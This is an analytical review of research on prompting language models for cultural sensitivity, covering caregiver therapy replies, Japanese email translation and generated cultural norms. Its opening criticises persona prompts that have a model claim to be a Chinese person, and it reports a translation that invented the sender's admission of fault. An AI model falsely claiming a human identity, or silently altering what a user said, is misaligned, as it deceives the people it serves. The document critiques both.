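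*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by Mowshowitz, quotes a rule on this from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Claude must never deceive someone into thinking they are talking with a person, and it must never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, even while playing another AI persona. The first requirement applies whether or not anyone asks, so Claude would break it with its first reply if it posted as a Chinese Redditor on a real forum, where readers expect the other users to be human.

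In an app that clearly labels its chatbot as an AI, "as a fellow Chinese person" is less likely to convince anyone that a human is typing. It would still be a false claim about the model's background, and Askell and colleagues want Claude to avoid deceptive actions in general. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* sets out the five values around which OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. One of them is honesty and transparency, and inventing a Chinese childhood to comfort someone is hard to reconcile with it.

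These documents cover only their own companies' models. A developer who builds a service on an open model, like those in CultureCare, has to write such a rule into the prompt. One sentence in the guidelines would do: "Don't claim a nationality, a family or experiences of your own." The seven CultureCare guidelines contain nothing similar, and the guideline prompt still tells the model to play a Redditor. Replacing cultural role-play with guidelines therefore removes the claim to share the writer's culture, but not necessarily the claim to be human.

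### Keeping the perspective and dropping the identity

There is a good case for keeping some form of role-play. It costs a few words, names the culture and needs no expert to write principles. And most of the objection to false identity is about wording. A prompt can ask for a perspective without assigning an identity:

- Identity: Reply as a Redditor from Chinese culture.
- Perspective: The writer grew up in a Chinese family. Consider how people from similar families might see this problem, then reply as an AI assistant. Don't claim to share the writer's background.

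There is some evidence that a role can help without making the model a member of the culture. Kamruzzaman and colleagues found that the personas "a culturally aware person" and "a well-traveled person" gave better results than using no persona for all four models on both datasets, though the gains for GPT-4o-mini were below one percentage point and not statistically significant. Even "a homebound person" did better than no persona in six of the eight model-dataset pairs, so experience of the world may not explain the gains. GPT-5 also matched national opinions better when Yao and colleagues gave it the role of a chatbot with a thorough knowledge of a country, which doesn't involve pretending to be human.

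Rewording the prompt would not fix the other problems. A model asked how Chinese families might see depression draws on the same training data as one told to play a Chinese person, and its description may be just as narrow or wrong as the models' descriptions of Americans. Asking for several perspectives, such as the parents' and their grown-up children's, might make the answer less narrow. None of these experiments tested that, or compared an identity prompt with a perspective prompt on the same posts.

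Such a comparison would be easy to run with the CultureCare posts, but raters would need to know when a reply comes from an AI. People may well prefer a reply from someone who claims to have grown up as they did, so researchers should check whether they still prefer it after learning that an AI made the claim.

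## A one-sentence cultural instruction judged by Chinese American caregivers

In *Cultural Prompting Improves the Empathy and Cultural Responsiveness of GPT-Generated Therapy Responses*, Xie, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested a short instruction that named the person's culture without telling the model to belong to it. Thirty-six Chinese American family caregivers judged the replies. They found GPT-4o more culturally competent and more empathetic with the instruction than without it. The instruction made little difference for DeepSeek-V3, an open model from a Chinese company.

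### The messages and the instruction

Six community partners who work with Chinese American caregivers helped the researchers develop six fictional caregivers. Each partner then wrote four messages for each character, in simplified or traditional Chinese, for a total of 144. The researchers used 45 after dropping near-duplicates, messages that were too general ("I am too stressed"), and messages with no obvious link to culture, such as one about getting a headache from hospital bills.

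This selection favours a cultural instruction. A real service would receive many messages about hospital bills, and the experiment can't show whether the instruction would improve those replies or just add Chinese values nobody asked for.

Acting as an AI therapist, each model answered every message twice, once with an extra cultural instruction and once without it. The system prompt came from earlier work on using GPT models to deliver problem-solving therapy. The extra instruction, placed at the start of the prompt, told the model to "fully consider" caregivers' Chinese background and to use "language, values, and communication styles that align with Chinese culture", so that the message would resonate with them. Xie and colleagues call the instruction one sentence, although their English translation has two.

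Xie and colleagues call the technique "cultural prompting". Tao and colleagues use the same term, but their survey prompts told a model that it was a human being from a given country. Xie's instruction names the caregiver's culture without giving the model a nationality, so it is a guideline prompt. It is much shorter than CultureCare's list of seven guidelines and, unlike that list, tells the model which culture to consider. Much of its effect might come from the word "Chinese" or from the request to adapt values and style.

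The plain prompt, which lacked the cultural instruction, was a fairly strong baseline because the models still received a Chinese system prompt and a Chinese message full of cultural context. Earlier research suggested that English prompts can flatten cultural differences, so the researchers translated the whole system prompt into Chinese for both versions.

### What the caregivers thought

Each participant read 20 messages with replies, five from each combination of model and prompt, in random order and without knowing which was which. They rated each set of five on three questionnaires:

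- **Cultural competence** (1 to 7): four items from a form on which patients rate a health provider's cultural knowledge, awareness and skill.
- **Cultural relevance** (1 to 5): a questionnaire that other researchers had used to assess culturally adapted psychological programmes.
- **Empathy** (1 to 5): whether the replies expressed warmth, showed an understanding of the caregiver's experience, and explored feelings the caregiver hadn't stated.

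At the end, participants chose the version they liked most and the one they liked least.

| | GPT-4o, plain → with instruction | DeepSeek-V3, plain → with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural competence | 4.01 → 5.00 | 4.08 → 4.26 |
| Cultural relevance | 2.96 → 3.63 | 2.98 → 3.22 |
| Empathy | 3.52 → 3.94 | 3.39 → 3.41 |
| Participants who liked it most | 5 → 19 | 4 → 8 |
| Participants who liked it least | 15 → 4 | 10 → 7 |

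GPT-4o's gains were statistically significant on all three ratings, but none of DeepSeek's were. GPT-4o's two cultural scores each rose by about a sixth of the available range, and its empathy score by about a tenth. An earlier study of a psychological programme had treated a cultural relevance score of 3.5 as good enough to go ahead, and only GPT-4o with the instruction scored above that. At least one participant still gave this version the lowest possible score for cultural competence.

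Nineteen participants picked GPT-4o with the instruction as their favourite version, compared with about nine expected by chance. GPT-4o without the instruction was the version that most people liked least.

Most of the complaints that Xie and colleagues quote about plain GPT-4o have little to do with culture. Participants found it "too official", said it "sounded like ChatGPT", and objected that it was wordy and avoided direct answers. They praised the adapted replies for showing care and making concrete suggestions, which would be improvements in any language. The instruction asks for a Chinese communication style, and part of its effect may have been to make GPT-4o's Chinese less stiff.

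Like CultureCare, the experiment did not test this with a control instruction, such as telling the model to write warmly and get to the point, although Xie and colleagues cite the placebo experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues.

#### Why DeepSeek gained so little

The researchers chose DeepSeek-V3 partly because it answers factual questions about China better than GPT-4o. But its plain replies scored almost the same as GPT-4o's on both cultural measures, so better factual knowledge evidently didn't make them feel more suitable.

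Xie and colleagues suggest that differences in training may explain why DeepSeek responded less to the instruction. They had also tuned the rest of the system prompt on GPT models and made no adjustments for DeepSeek. A prompt written for DeepSeek might have closed some of the gap. With only 36 participants, the experiment could also have missed small real gains in its cultural scores. A hidden gain in empathy is less likely, because the average rose by only 0.02. (Xie and colleagues list an effect size of 0.43 for this change, which is hard to reconcile with a difference so close to zero.)

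With the instruction, GPT-4o also wrote longer replies than DeepSeek, apparently to fit in more cultural material. Length alone may not have made them seem more empathetic. In *SENSE-7* (2025), a study of perceived empathy in conversations with AI, reply length had no significant effect on empathy ratings across 695 conversations. Longer replies could still have raised the cultural scores, as they may have done in CultureCare.

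### Did cultural fit make the replies seem more empathetic?

Xie and colleagues argue that the instruction made GPT-4o's replies fit the culture better, and that this made the replies seem more empathetic. They tested this with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step.

For each participant, they calculated how much higher GPT-4o scored with the instruction than without it, on cultural relevance and on empathy. The line that best fitted these gains was

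empathy gain = 0.05 + 0.54 × relevance gain

Participants who saw a one-point larger gain in relevance therefore tended to see about half a point more gain in empathy. The 0.05 is the predicted empathy gain for someone who saw no gain in relevance, and it wasn't significantly different from zero. At the average relevance gain of 0.67, the line predicts an empathy gain of 0.41, close to the 0.42 in the results. The same calculation for cultural competence gives −0.07 + 0.49 × 0.99 = 0.42.

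In this model, nearly all of the average gain in empathy was associated with the gain in cultural fit. Xie and colleagues give a lower figure of 40–50%, which seems to come from the adjusted R² values of the two analyses, 0.41 and 0.49. Those values measure how well the fitted line accounts for differences between participants, not the share of the average gain associated with cultural fit.

#### What the analysis can't show

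The researchers have good evidence that the instruction raised GPT-4o's scores, because they controlled which replies had it. They couldn't control how culturally relevant each participant found a reply, so it is less clear whether cultural relevance explains the increase. If the instruction mainly made GPT-4o more direct, participants who like directness might have given it higher marks on every questionnaire, and the analysis would have credited cultural fit. Participants might also have found a reply more culturally relevant because it felt caring. Both are possible because the same people filled in all the questionnaires about the same replies.

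This is a general weakness of mediation analysis. Rohrer, Hünermund and colleagues, in *That's a lot to PROCESS! Pitfalls of Popular Path Models*, explain that a claim about mediation combines two causal claims, in this case that the instruction improves cultural fit and that cultural fit increases empathy. An experiment that varies only the instruction can establish the first but not the second. Kisbu-Sakarya, MacKinnon and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables*, simulated studies in which an unmeasured variable affected both the intermediate step and the outcome, and every method of analysis they used gave biased estimates.

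When each participant rates both versions, subtracting one score from the other cancels out any tendency to give everything high marks. But as *Selecting a Within- or Between-Subject Design for Mediation* points out, this design assumes that seeing one version doesn't affect how people rate the other. A plain reply may well seem colder after one that recognises your devotion to your mother. Randomising the order spreads this effect between the versions but doesn't remove it.

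The small sample also doesn't rule out other ways the instruction could have made replies seem more empathetic. In the analysis of cultural competence, the margin of error includes a direct effect of about 0.2 points, nearly half the total gain. A better test would vary cultural fit directly. Researchers could write pairs of replies with the same warmth, length and advice, put cultural content in only one of each pair, and see whether people still found that reply more empathetic.

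### Does naming filial duty help or presume?

Xie and colleagues quote two of GPT-4o's replies to someone facing a hard decision about their mother. The plain reply said, "It's completely normal to feel uncertain in a situation like this", and asked about their biggest concern about the decision. The adapted reply acknowledged their distress and told them, "Your sense of duty and filial piety are clear." It added that any decision would reflect their care for their mother, then asked which part of caregiving was causing the most stress.

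Neither reply gives advice. The plain one could have been written to anyone, but it stays on the caregiver's decision, while the adapted one moves on to stress in general. Xie and colleagues don't print the caregiver's message, so it's unclear whether the caregiver wrote about duty. If they did, the adapted reply responds to something that mattered to them. Otherwise, GPT-4o inferred their motives from their background.

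The guess matters because filial piety, the duty of children to respect and care for their parents, can be a comfort or a burden. Xiao, Patrician and colleagues (2024) distinguish two forms in *Filial piety and older adult caregiving among Chinese and Chinese-American families*. In the reciprocal form, grown children care for their parents out of gratitude, which research links to better mental health. In the authoritarian form, they obey their parents and suppress their own wishes, which puts their mental health at risk. GPT-4o's praise could reinforce either form.

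The link between filial piety and the burden of caregiving is also weak. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *The experiences of East Asian dementia caregivers in filial culture*, pooled three studies of 611 caregivers and found that those with stronger filial piety felt slightly less burdened (r = −0.18). They excluded a fourth study, of 98 Korean women, because its result differed so much from the others. There, those with stronger filial piety felt more burdened (r = 0.26). Most participants in Xie's experiment were also women (28 of 36).

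Caregivers don't agree on what filial piety requires, either. In the research that Wang and colleagues reviewed, some thought it was filial to choose a good nursing home and visit often, while others saw using a nursing home as a betrayal of their duty. Xiao and colleagues describe Lee, a 50-year-old woman who chose a nursing home for her 81-year-old father and visits him every day. She feels respect and gratitude toward him but doesn't believe she is obliged to live with him.

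Lee might be relieved to read that any decision she makes reflects her care. This is the best part of the adapted reply because it doesn't make filial piety depend on keeping a parent at home. But a caregiver whose mother mistreated them might find the praise painful, and might then find it harder to admit resentment.

Praise for duty could also encourage people to put up with too much. Interviews with 12 families in *Recognizing Caregiving Needs of Chinese American Older Adults and Exploring Chatbots Utilization* (Liang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) suggested that a culture of self-restraint and endurance leads caregivers to undervalue their own psychological needs. Filial piety also made it harder for the generations to talk to each other.

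Most participants probably liked this kind of recognition, judging by the overall ratings, but there are no separate ratings for this reply. A safer reply, in keeping with cultural humility, would be: "Some people feel torn between what they owe a parent and what they can manage. Is that part of this for you?"

### Who took part, and what the experiment left out

The 36 participants were 51 years old on average. They had lived in the United States for an average of 21 years, and all had lived there for at least eight. At least 32 had a bachelor's degree or higher. Recent immigrants with little schooling might want something quite different from a chatbot. Ratings were not significantly linked to age, education or time in the country, but a group this small and similar was unlikely to reveal a link.

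Participants also judged single replies to messages that other people had written. A caregiver who is touched by the first mention of filial piety may be tired of it by the fifth reply, especially after trying to change the subject.

No independent study has replicated this result yet. *Evaluating the Cultural Relevance of AI Therapist Responses for Chinese American Caregivers* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also reports that GPT-4o improved with cultural context, but its 36 participants appear to be the same people.

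Later work by the same team suggests that developers can do better than a short instruction. For her dissertation, *Cultural Adaptation and Evaluation of LLM-Driven Mental Health Conversational Agents*, Xie (2025) worked with experts to build a database of caregivers' cultural difficulties and examples of good replies. A chatbot that looked up relevant entries during a conversation got higher ratings for cultural responsiveness and empathy than one adapted only through its prompt. In a separate randomised study, it improved Chinese American caregivers' emotional well-being in the short term more than an unadapted chatbot did. That study offers rare evidence about how people felt after using a culturally adapted system, but it didn't test the short instruction.

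Xie and colleagues didn't give either model a Chinese identity, so their experiment can't show whether a guideline works better than cultural role-play. A third prompt beginning "You are a Chinese American therapist" would have allowed a direct comparison on the same 45 messages, but each participant would have had to read five more replies per model.

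## Workplace email for Japanese readers: naming the reader or explaining the norms

The instruction in the caregiver experiment named the reader's culture without explaining its norms to GPT-4o. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, tested whether explaining the norms also helps. They had GPT-4.5 translate workplace emails from American English into Japanese, and 50 native speakers rated the results. The emails scored highest when the prompt explained Japanese business etiquette, but not significantly higher than when it only named the reader and asked for suitable language.

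### Three prompts for the same five emails

Native speakers of American English who worked at a large technology company wrote five fictional emails from an employee to a supervisor. The employee asks for a deadline extension, declines an out-of-hours work event, disagrees with an unrealistic timeline, apologises for sending incorrect data, or gives thanks for an approved proposal. GPT-4.5 translated each email under three prompts, which ran as follows in shortened form:

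- Translate only: Please translate the following email to Japanese.
- Reader named: You are an experienced bilingual translator who knows Japanese business etiquette. Translate this email from a US-based subordinate to a Japanese supervisor. Follow Japanese communication norms, sound natural, and use a polite, respectful tone.
- Norms explained: All of the above, plus a paragraph on etiquette. Address superiors by surname and job title, open and close with set phrases, and use *keigo* (honorific language) throughout. Communication is often indirect, people avoid direct refusals, and subordinates show humility and apologise more when they impose on a superior.

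Naming a recipient tells the model who will read the email, not whom to imitate, so it isn't role-play. The second and third prompts also assign a role, but it is a professional one. A translator needn't be Japanese, and the email is still written on the American employee's behalf. The experiment therefore doesn't test cultural role-play.

Comparing the last two prompts is more useful. Both name the reader and assign the same role, so the difference in their results shows what stating the norms adds when the prompt already identifies the culture. CultureCare couldn't measure this because its guideline prompt didn't name the culture. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of stating the norms, though, because the third prompt also includes instructions to add softening language and phrases that convey humility.

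### One request in three versions

In the request email, the employee asks for two more days on a report because a dashboard it depends on is out of date. The dashboard's owner has promised to update it within 24 hours. The employee apologises for any inconvenience and promises to learn the update schedule.

To compare the translations, Tenzer and colleagues used a coding scheme from cross-cultural pragmatics, the study of how people in different cultures use language to do things such as apologise or refuse. It covers three dimensions:

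- Formality: the names and titles the writer uses.
- Directness: whether the writer mentions "I" or "you", and how openly they state what they want. "I'm asking you to clean the kitchen" is very direct, while "You've been busy here, haven't you?" only hints.
- Mitigation: words that soften a message, words that intensify it, and supporting sentences such as reasons or apologies.

With the translate-only prompt, GPT-4.5 kept the supervisor's first name and added the polite suffix *-san* or *-sama*. It also dropped every "I", as Japanese writers normally would. When the prompt named the reader, it used surnames instead of first names. When the prompt explained the norms, it signed with the employee's full name and added the phrase "my failure to check properly" to the request.

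The English email contains no such admission and attributes the late report to the dashboard. Tenzer and colleagues count the phrase as self-deprecation, a Japanese way of softening a request, and it may well sound natural to a Japanese supervisor. But an employee who can't read Japanese wouldn't know they had accepted the blame for the delay.

The third prompt also recommends a job title such as *buchō* (department head), but neither the prompt nor the request email gives the supervisor's rank. A real translation tool would have to look up the rank, ask for it or guess.

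The table shows how often selected features appeared across all five emails.

| Feature | English original | Translate only | Reader named | Norms explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Surnames | 0 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Job titles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Phrases with the writer as agent ("I") | 19 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Softening words and forms, total | 12 | 9 | 5 | 13 |
| Self-deprecation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
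| Intensifying words, total | 7 | 7 | 15 | 13 |
| Apology before the main point | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Securing agreement in advance | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Tenzer and colleagues expected each prompt to move the emails a step closer to Japanese norms, and they report such a progression for four of their six categories. The counts support it mainly for names and titles. Intensifying words, which mostly strengthened apologies and thanks, doubled when the prompt named the reader and then fell slightly when it explained the norms. All three prompts removed "I" almost completely. (It survived only in the apology email, where Japanese writers do name themselves to accept responsibility.)

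Directness hardly changed, even though the third prompt describes Japanese communication as indirect. GPT-4.5 seems to have followed concrete advice about titles and signatures more readily than a general description of style. However, there were only 15 translations, all coded by one native speaker, so a difference of one or two means little.

### What native speakers thought

The 50 raters were native Japanese speakers recruited online, 41 of them women, with an average age of 44. Each read all 15 translations in random order, never seeing two versions of the same email in a row. They rated from 1 to 7 how well the politeness, directness and formality suited the situation, and how willing they would be to go along with the email.

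| Average rating | Translate only | Reader named | Norms explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate tone | 5.52 | 5.72 | 5.83 |
| Willingness to comply | 5.41 | 5.55 | 5.64 |

The prompt had a statistically significant effect on tone (F = 9.44, p < 0.001) and on willingness to comply (F = 6.16, p = 0.004). Once raters' general tendency to score high or low is set aside, the prompt was linked to 16% of the remaining variation in tone ratings and 11% in compliance ratings (partial eta squared = 0.16 and 0.11).

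The next table compares the prompts in pairs. The p-values are corrected for three comparisons. The effect size d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences across raters. With 50 raters, this equals t/√50, where t is the test statistic. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Comparison | Appropriate tone | Willingness to comply |
|---|---|---|
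| Reader named vs translate only | +0.20 (p = 0.008, d = 0.45) | +0.13 (p = 0.061, d = 0.31) |
| Norms explained vs translate only | +0.31 (p = 0.002, d = 0.52) | +0.23 (p = 0.011, d = 0.43) |
| Norms explained vs reader named | +0.11 (p = 0.330, d = 0.23) | +0.10 (p = 0.429, d = 0.21) |

Explicit guidance therefore did not clearly score higher than naming the reader on either rating. A second analysis, which allowed for differences between raters and between emails, gave the same result. The full gain in tone over the plain prompt was small, at 0.31 points or about 5% of the available range, partly because the plain translations already scored well.

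The journal version of the study, *Prompting for Pragmatics* (2026), describes a "threshold effect", in which both culturally informed prompts beat the plain one but explaining the norms adds no significant further gain. The earlier results don't establish a threshold. Explaining the norms raised willingness to comply by a further 0.10, nearly as much as naming the reader had (0.13), which looks more like a gradual rise. A gain that isn't significant may also still be real. The range for the extra gain in tone, calculated in the same way as the study's other margins of error, is about −0.06 to +0.28, so explaining the norms might add nothing to tone, or it might add more than naming the reader did.

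The raters' task also limits what the scores can show. They never saw the English originals, so they couldn't tell that an admission of fault was invented, and it could only have made the email seem more polite. They also rated their willingness to comply with a thank-you email, which asks for nothing. The averages pool all five emails, so smaller effects on the other four could hide a real benefit for the refusal.

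### Was it the reader, the rank or the role?

Tenzer and colleagues conclude that people who know little about a culture can get noticeably better translations by adding "one straightforward line of cultural context", but their reader-named prompt adds more than that. It also assigns a role, states who outranks whom, and asks for politeness and Japanese norms. Any of these could have produced the gain. The word "Japanese" is perhaps the least likely cause, because the translate-only prompt also implies a Japanese reader by asking for Japanese.

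Other translation experiments have tested some of these elements separately. Lai and Li (2026), in *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5.2 translate four Spanish newspaper editorials into Chinese with a plain prompt, a translator role, information about the publication, or both. Human evaluators gave the highest marks to the prompt with both. But Lai and Li cite an earlier experiment in which the translator role worked best and a brief about context and purpose did worse than a basic prompt, so the role can't be ruled out as a cause of the gain in the email study.

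*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, 2026) offers a closer parallel. It splits translation instructions into the situation, such as a conversation between two female friends, and the desired tone, such as casual language. An open model, Gemma 3 27B, translated 504 English texts into each of five languages with either part, both or neither. A model judge scored how well each translation suited its purpose on a scale from 0 to 100.

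| Language | Neither | Situation only | Tone only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 89.0 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 98.3 |
| Indonesian | 83.4 | 96.5 | 95.9 | 98.6 |
| Ukrainian | 90.7 | 95.4 | 94.5 | 96.9 |
| Khmer | 72.3 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 80.2 |
| Javanese | 77.2 | 80.2 | 82.9 | 84.4 |

For French, Indonesian and Ukrainian, describing the situation alone achieved 69–86% of the gain from the full instruction. The model could infer how friends talk. For Javanese, which has elaborate levels of politeness and far less training data, describing the situation achieved only 42% of the gain, while stating the tone achieved 79%. Tenzer and colleagues also expect that naming the reader will be enough only for languages and cultures that are well represented in a model's training data. Japanese is one of these, so explaining the norms may help more in Javanese than the small gain they found in Japanese.

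The evidence for Khmer and Javanese is weaker because the judge agreed only moderately with native speakers in those languages. The judge also saw the full instruction each time, so part of its score reflects whether the model followed it. Still, the full instructions also raised GPT-5.4's average score across the five languages by 10.4 points, so the benefit isn't limited to older or smaller models.

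Extra instructions can make very small models translate worse. *Prompt-Based Interventions and Evaluation Challenges in Culturally Aware Dialogue Translation* (Fong and Hayashi) tested Llama 3.1 8B on translating business conversations into Japanese. With a plain prompt, 92% of its translations were usable, meaning that none of the text was missing, untranslated or in Roman letters. Adding instructions about context, along with formality, culture or both, cut this to 72%. Instructions did more harm to Gemma 3 4B's Javanese translations, raising the rate of complete failures, such as answering in the wrong language, from 7.0% to 45.5%.

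### When a country's manners don't fit the office

The etiquette paragraph describes a junior employee writing to a superior in a traditional Japanese company, but the emails in the experiment come from a multinational technology firm where staff call supervisors by their first names. Suppose a manager in its Tokyo office, Yuki Sato, has asked her American team to call her Yuki. An email that suddenly addresses her as "Department Head Sato" would follow Japanese etiquette but ignore her request, and she might wonder what she had done to upset the sender.

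Honorifics also depend on more than nationality and rank. In a test of Japanese usage from *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026), a model must choose the right verb form for a stated relationship, such as a junior employee addressing a client's senior manager. The wrong answers mean the same thing but have the wrong level of politeness. Other questions depend on whether a person belongs to the speaker's own group. A rule to use titles for superiors would fail when an employee talks about her boss to a client. She would never drop his title in the office, but she normally does with a client because he then counts as part of her own side.

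General advice to be indirect can even defeat the purpose of an email. Tenzer and colleagues give the example of a Japanese employee who, asked whether a report will be ready by five, answers "It is possible" to signal doubt. A supervisor used to such answers would understand, but one who has worked with Americans for ten years and knows the sender is American might take the phrase literally. The raters judged whether the tone of the email declining an evening event was suitable, but nobody checked whether they understood that the employee wasn't coming.

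The traditional rules are still a sensible default for a first email to a stranger, where too much formality usually does less harm than too little. But anything the sender knows about the particular reader should override them. For an email to Yuki Sato, the sender could write this prompt: "She asks her team to use first names. Keep that, and make it clear that I can't attend."

A translation tool could gather some of this information from earlier emails in the thread. Merx and colleagues found that giving Gemma 3 27B the surrounding paragraph lowered its average score by 2.3 points, but having the model first use the paragraph to write itself a short brief on setting, audience and tone raised its score by 6.5 points. That was 71% of the gain from instructions that people had checked and edited. The NormCraft experiments similarly generate norms for each situation. The sender could read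 the model's brief before sending the email and correct it where it misjudges the relationship. They would also need an English translation of the finished email to catch additions such as "my failure to check properly".

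## Norms written for the situation: NormCraft and related tests

The Japanese etiquette paragraph was the same for all five emails, even the thank-you note, where advice about refusals was irrelevant. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write new guidance for each question. One model, the norm generator, reads the question and writes up to three norms that apply to it. A second model, the responder, answers with those norms in its context. The responder's weights stay fixed, so the norms work like a guideline prompt that changes with every question.

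In one example, a user asks for advice on sunscreen. When its prompt includes a local norm, the responder also recommends suitable clothing. Some travellers would welcome this, while others would find it presumptuous. The experiments measure only whether the norm appears in the reply, and they don't include cultural role-play.

### How the generator learns to state a norm

The main generator is Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that Zhang and colleagues trained on 1,290 examples drawn from 610 norms covering 124 countries and regions. For many of the norms, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three scenarios: one where the person hasn't acted yet, one where they follow the norm, and one where they break it.

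In one training example, a visitor to a home in Iraq follows the host into a side room after a meal to continue their conversation in private. The correct output is that guests usually stay with the family in the main room and that this visitor didn't. It doesn't call the visitor rude or recommend an apology. Training on all three kinds of scenario should teach the generator to produce the same norm whatever the person did, rather than present one visitor's behaviour as the local custom.

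Under its instructions, the generator must state which group and setting a norm applies to, and must never guess someone's ethnicity or religion from their name or language. The responder's prompt includes a warning that the background knowledge "may be incomplete or wrong" and an instruction to use it only when relevant.

### Coverage and Faithfulness

The main test used 483 questions from SafeWorld, a collection in which each question comes with a reference norm. A model judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, listed the claims about norms in each reply (n) and counted how many matched the reference norm (m). Two scores follow:

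Coverage = share of replies in which m is at least 1

Faithfulness = average of m/n across all replies, counting a reply with no such claims as 0

Suppose someone visiting a family in Iran is still hungry and asks what to say when the host offers more food. The reference norm is to decline politely at first and then accept. Three invented replies would score as follows:

| Reply | Claims about norms (n) | Matches (m) | Covered? | m/n |
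|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline once before accepting, take your shoes off, bring sweets, let the elders start | 4 | 1 | Yes | 0.25 |
| Decline once before accepting, because hosts don't treat a first refusal as final | 2 | 2 | Yes | 1 |
| If you're hungry, just say yes and thank them | 0 | 0 | No | 0 |

Coverage is 2/3, or 67%, and Faithfulness is (0.25 + 1 + 0)/3, or 42%. The first reply loses points on Faithfulness because its advice about shoes and sweets doesn't match the reference, even if that advice is accurate. A long reply that lists many customs can therefore score well on Coverage and badly on Faithfulness. Neither score measures whether the visitor wanted to follow the custom.

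### What the norms added

The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B as the responder on SafeWorld and on 1,885 questions from CultureBank, whose reference descriptions of customs come from TikTok and Reddit. Each cell gives Coverage, then Faithfulness, in percent.

| What the responder had in view | SafeWorld | CultureBank |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 52.4 / 31.7 | 81.3 / 17.2 |
| Its own step-by-step reasoning | 57.6 / 37.7 | 77.1 / 19.7 |
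| Three norms retrieved by keyword | 50.9 / 30.8 | 45.3 / 13.5 |
| Three norms retrieved by meaning | 49.1 / 27.8 | 50.1 / 15.4 |
| Norms from the untrained generator | 72.7 / 43.4 | 67.7 / 18.6 |
| Norms from the untrained generator, shown three examples | 74.1 / 49.3 | 74.9 / 23.7 |
| Norms from the trained generator | 76.8 / 53.2 | 81.6 / 28.1 |
| Norms from Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.3 / 49.4 | Not reported |

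On SafeWorld, norms from the untrained generator raised Coverage by 20 points, while retrieved norms slightly lowered it. The retrieved norms came from a pool of 2,016 statements taken from the generator's training data, and the search could easily return a custom from the wrong country. They added cultural text to the prompt without fitting the question, so their failure suggests that the gain from generated norms didn't come just from having more such text. This result isn't evidence against retrieval in general, since a pool this small may often have lacked the right norm.

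The generator had an unfair advantage. For 407 of the 483 questions, it was told to identify the norm that the user's conduct violated, which revealed that there was a violation. The responder got no such hint when it answered alone, and when it reasoned step by step first, it was also told not to invent a conflict. Some of the 20 points probably came from the hint.

Better knowledge can't explain the whole gain either, because Coverage reached 75.4% when an untrained Qwen3.5-4B wrote the norms for a responder that was the same model. Norms from a model with 0.8 billion parameters, a fifth of the responder's size, still raised it to 63.1%. The responder had apparently already learned many of these norms but left them out of its responses until a separate step supplied them. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit by calling one model twice.

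Training the generator mainly improved Faithfulness. Claude Opus 5.5 included the reference norm in more replies than the trained generator did, but a larger share of the claims in those replies didn't match the norm.

#### Why untrained norms hurt on CultureBank

On CultureBank, norms from the untrained generator lowered Coverage from 81.3% to 67.7%, partly because of the scoring. When a generator's output was unusable, for instance because of a formatting error, the researchers gave it a zero on CultureBank. On SafeWorld, they used the responder's plain answer instead.

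Replies on CultureBank could also be six times as long. At that length, an unguided responder can mention enough customs to include the right one, which would explain its high Coverage and low Faithfulness. Guidance that focuses on three norms may narrow the reply, so it could leave out the right custom if those norms are the wrong ones. Norms from the trained generator left Coverage almost unchanged and raised Faithfulness by 11 points.

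#### The human check

Two people scored replies to 50 of the SafeWorld scenarios without knowing which system had written them. Unguided replies scored 51% for Coverage, replies with norms from the trained generator scored 73%, and replies with norms from an untrained generator that had seen three examples scored 75%. The last two scores are too close to show which generator is better, because the margin of error for the difference runs from 14 points in favour of the examples to 10 in favour of training. The untrained generator is easier for developers to use, since it needs only three examples in its prompt.

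The raters and the judge gave similar scores, never more than 9 points apart for any system. But the raters were matching claims with a reference norm, not assessing whether a reply suited the person who asked.

#### Larger responders gain less

Zhang and colleagues gave norms from the trained generator to 14 responders, and all of them improved on SafeWorld. In the Qwen3.5 family, the gain in Coverage fell from 36 points for the smallest model to 13.5 for the largest (27 billion parameters). None of the responders was a frontier model, and the trend suggests that a frontier model would gain less. The norms slightly lowered the largest Qwen model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about social norms, where it already scored 99.3%.

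### From a country's name to an explicit rule

NormCraft's norms are quite specific. The CultureCare guidelines, such as "respect cultural differences", are much more general. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024), in *NormAd*, tested how specific the context has to be, using 2,633 etiquette stories from the collection that Kamruzzaman and colleagues later used to test personas. In one, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed it. The model must decide whether this was acceptable, unacceptable or neutral, with one of three kinds of context:

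- Country: Egypt.
- Value and country: Egypt, plus appreciation for the effort the host put into the meal.
- Rule of thumb: it is correct to leave a little food to signify abundance and show appreciation.

The value alone could easily mislead, because Michael cleared his plate to show appreciation. Only the rule settles the matter.

Even when given the rule, the best models of 2024 got fewer than 82% of situations right, compared with 95.6% for two graduate students. When given a value and a country instead, models got fewer than 60% right, while people stayed above 90% in a small test covering India, China and South Korea. The models did worse when someone had broken a norm or the norm was irrelevant, which Rao and colleagues suggest may reflect a tendency to agree.

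Newer models have largely overcome the difficulty with explicit rules. *The Culture Within* includes a similar but easier test, with two options instead of three. Qwen-3.5-27B chose correctly 98% of the time when given the country and the norm. In another part of the study, three models wrote advice in their own words for 9,261 scenarios. The table gives the percentage of replies that fitted the documented norm.

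| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation only | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| True norm | 76.0 | 77.4 | 82.4 |
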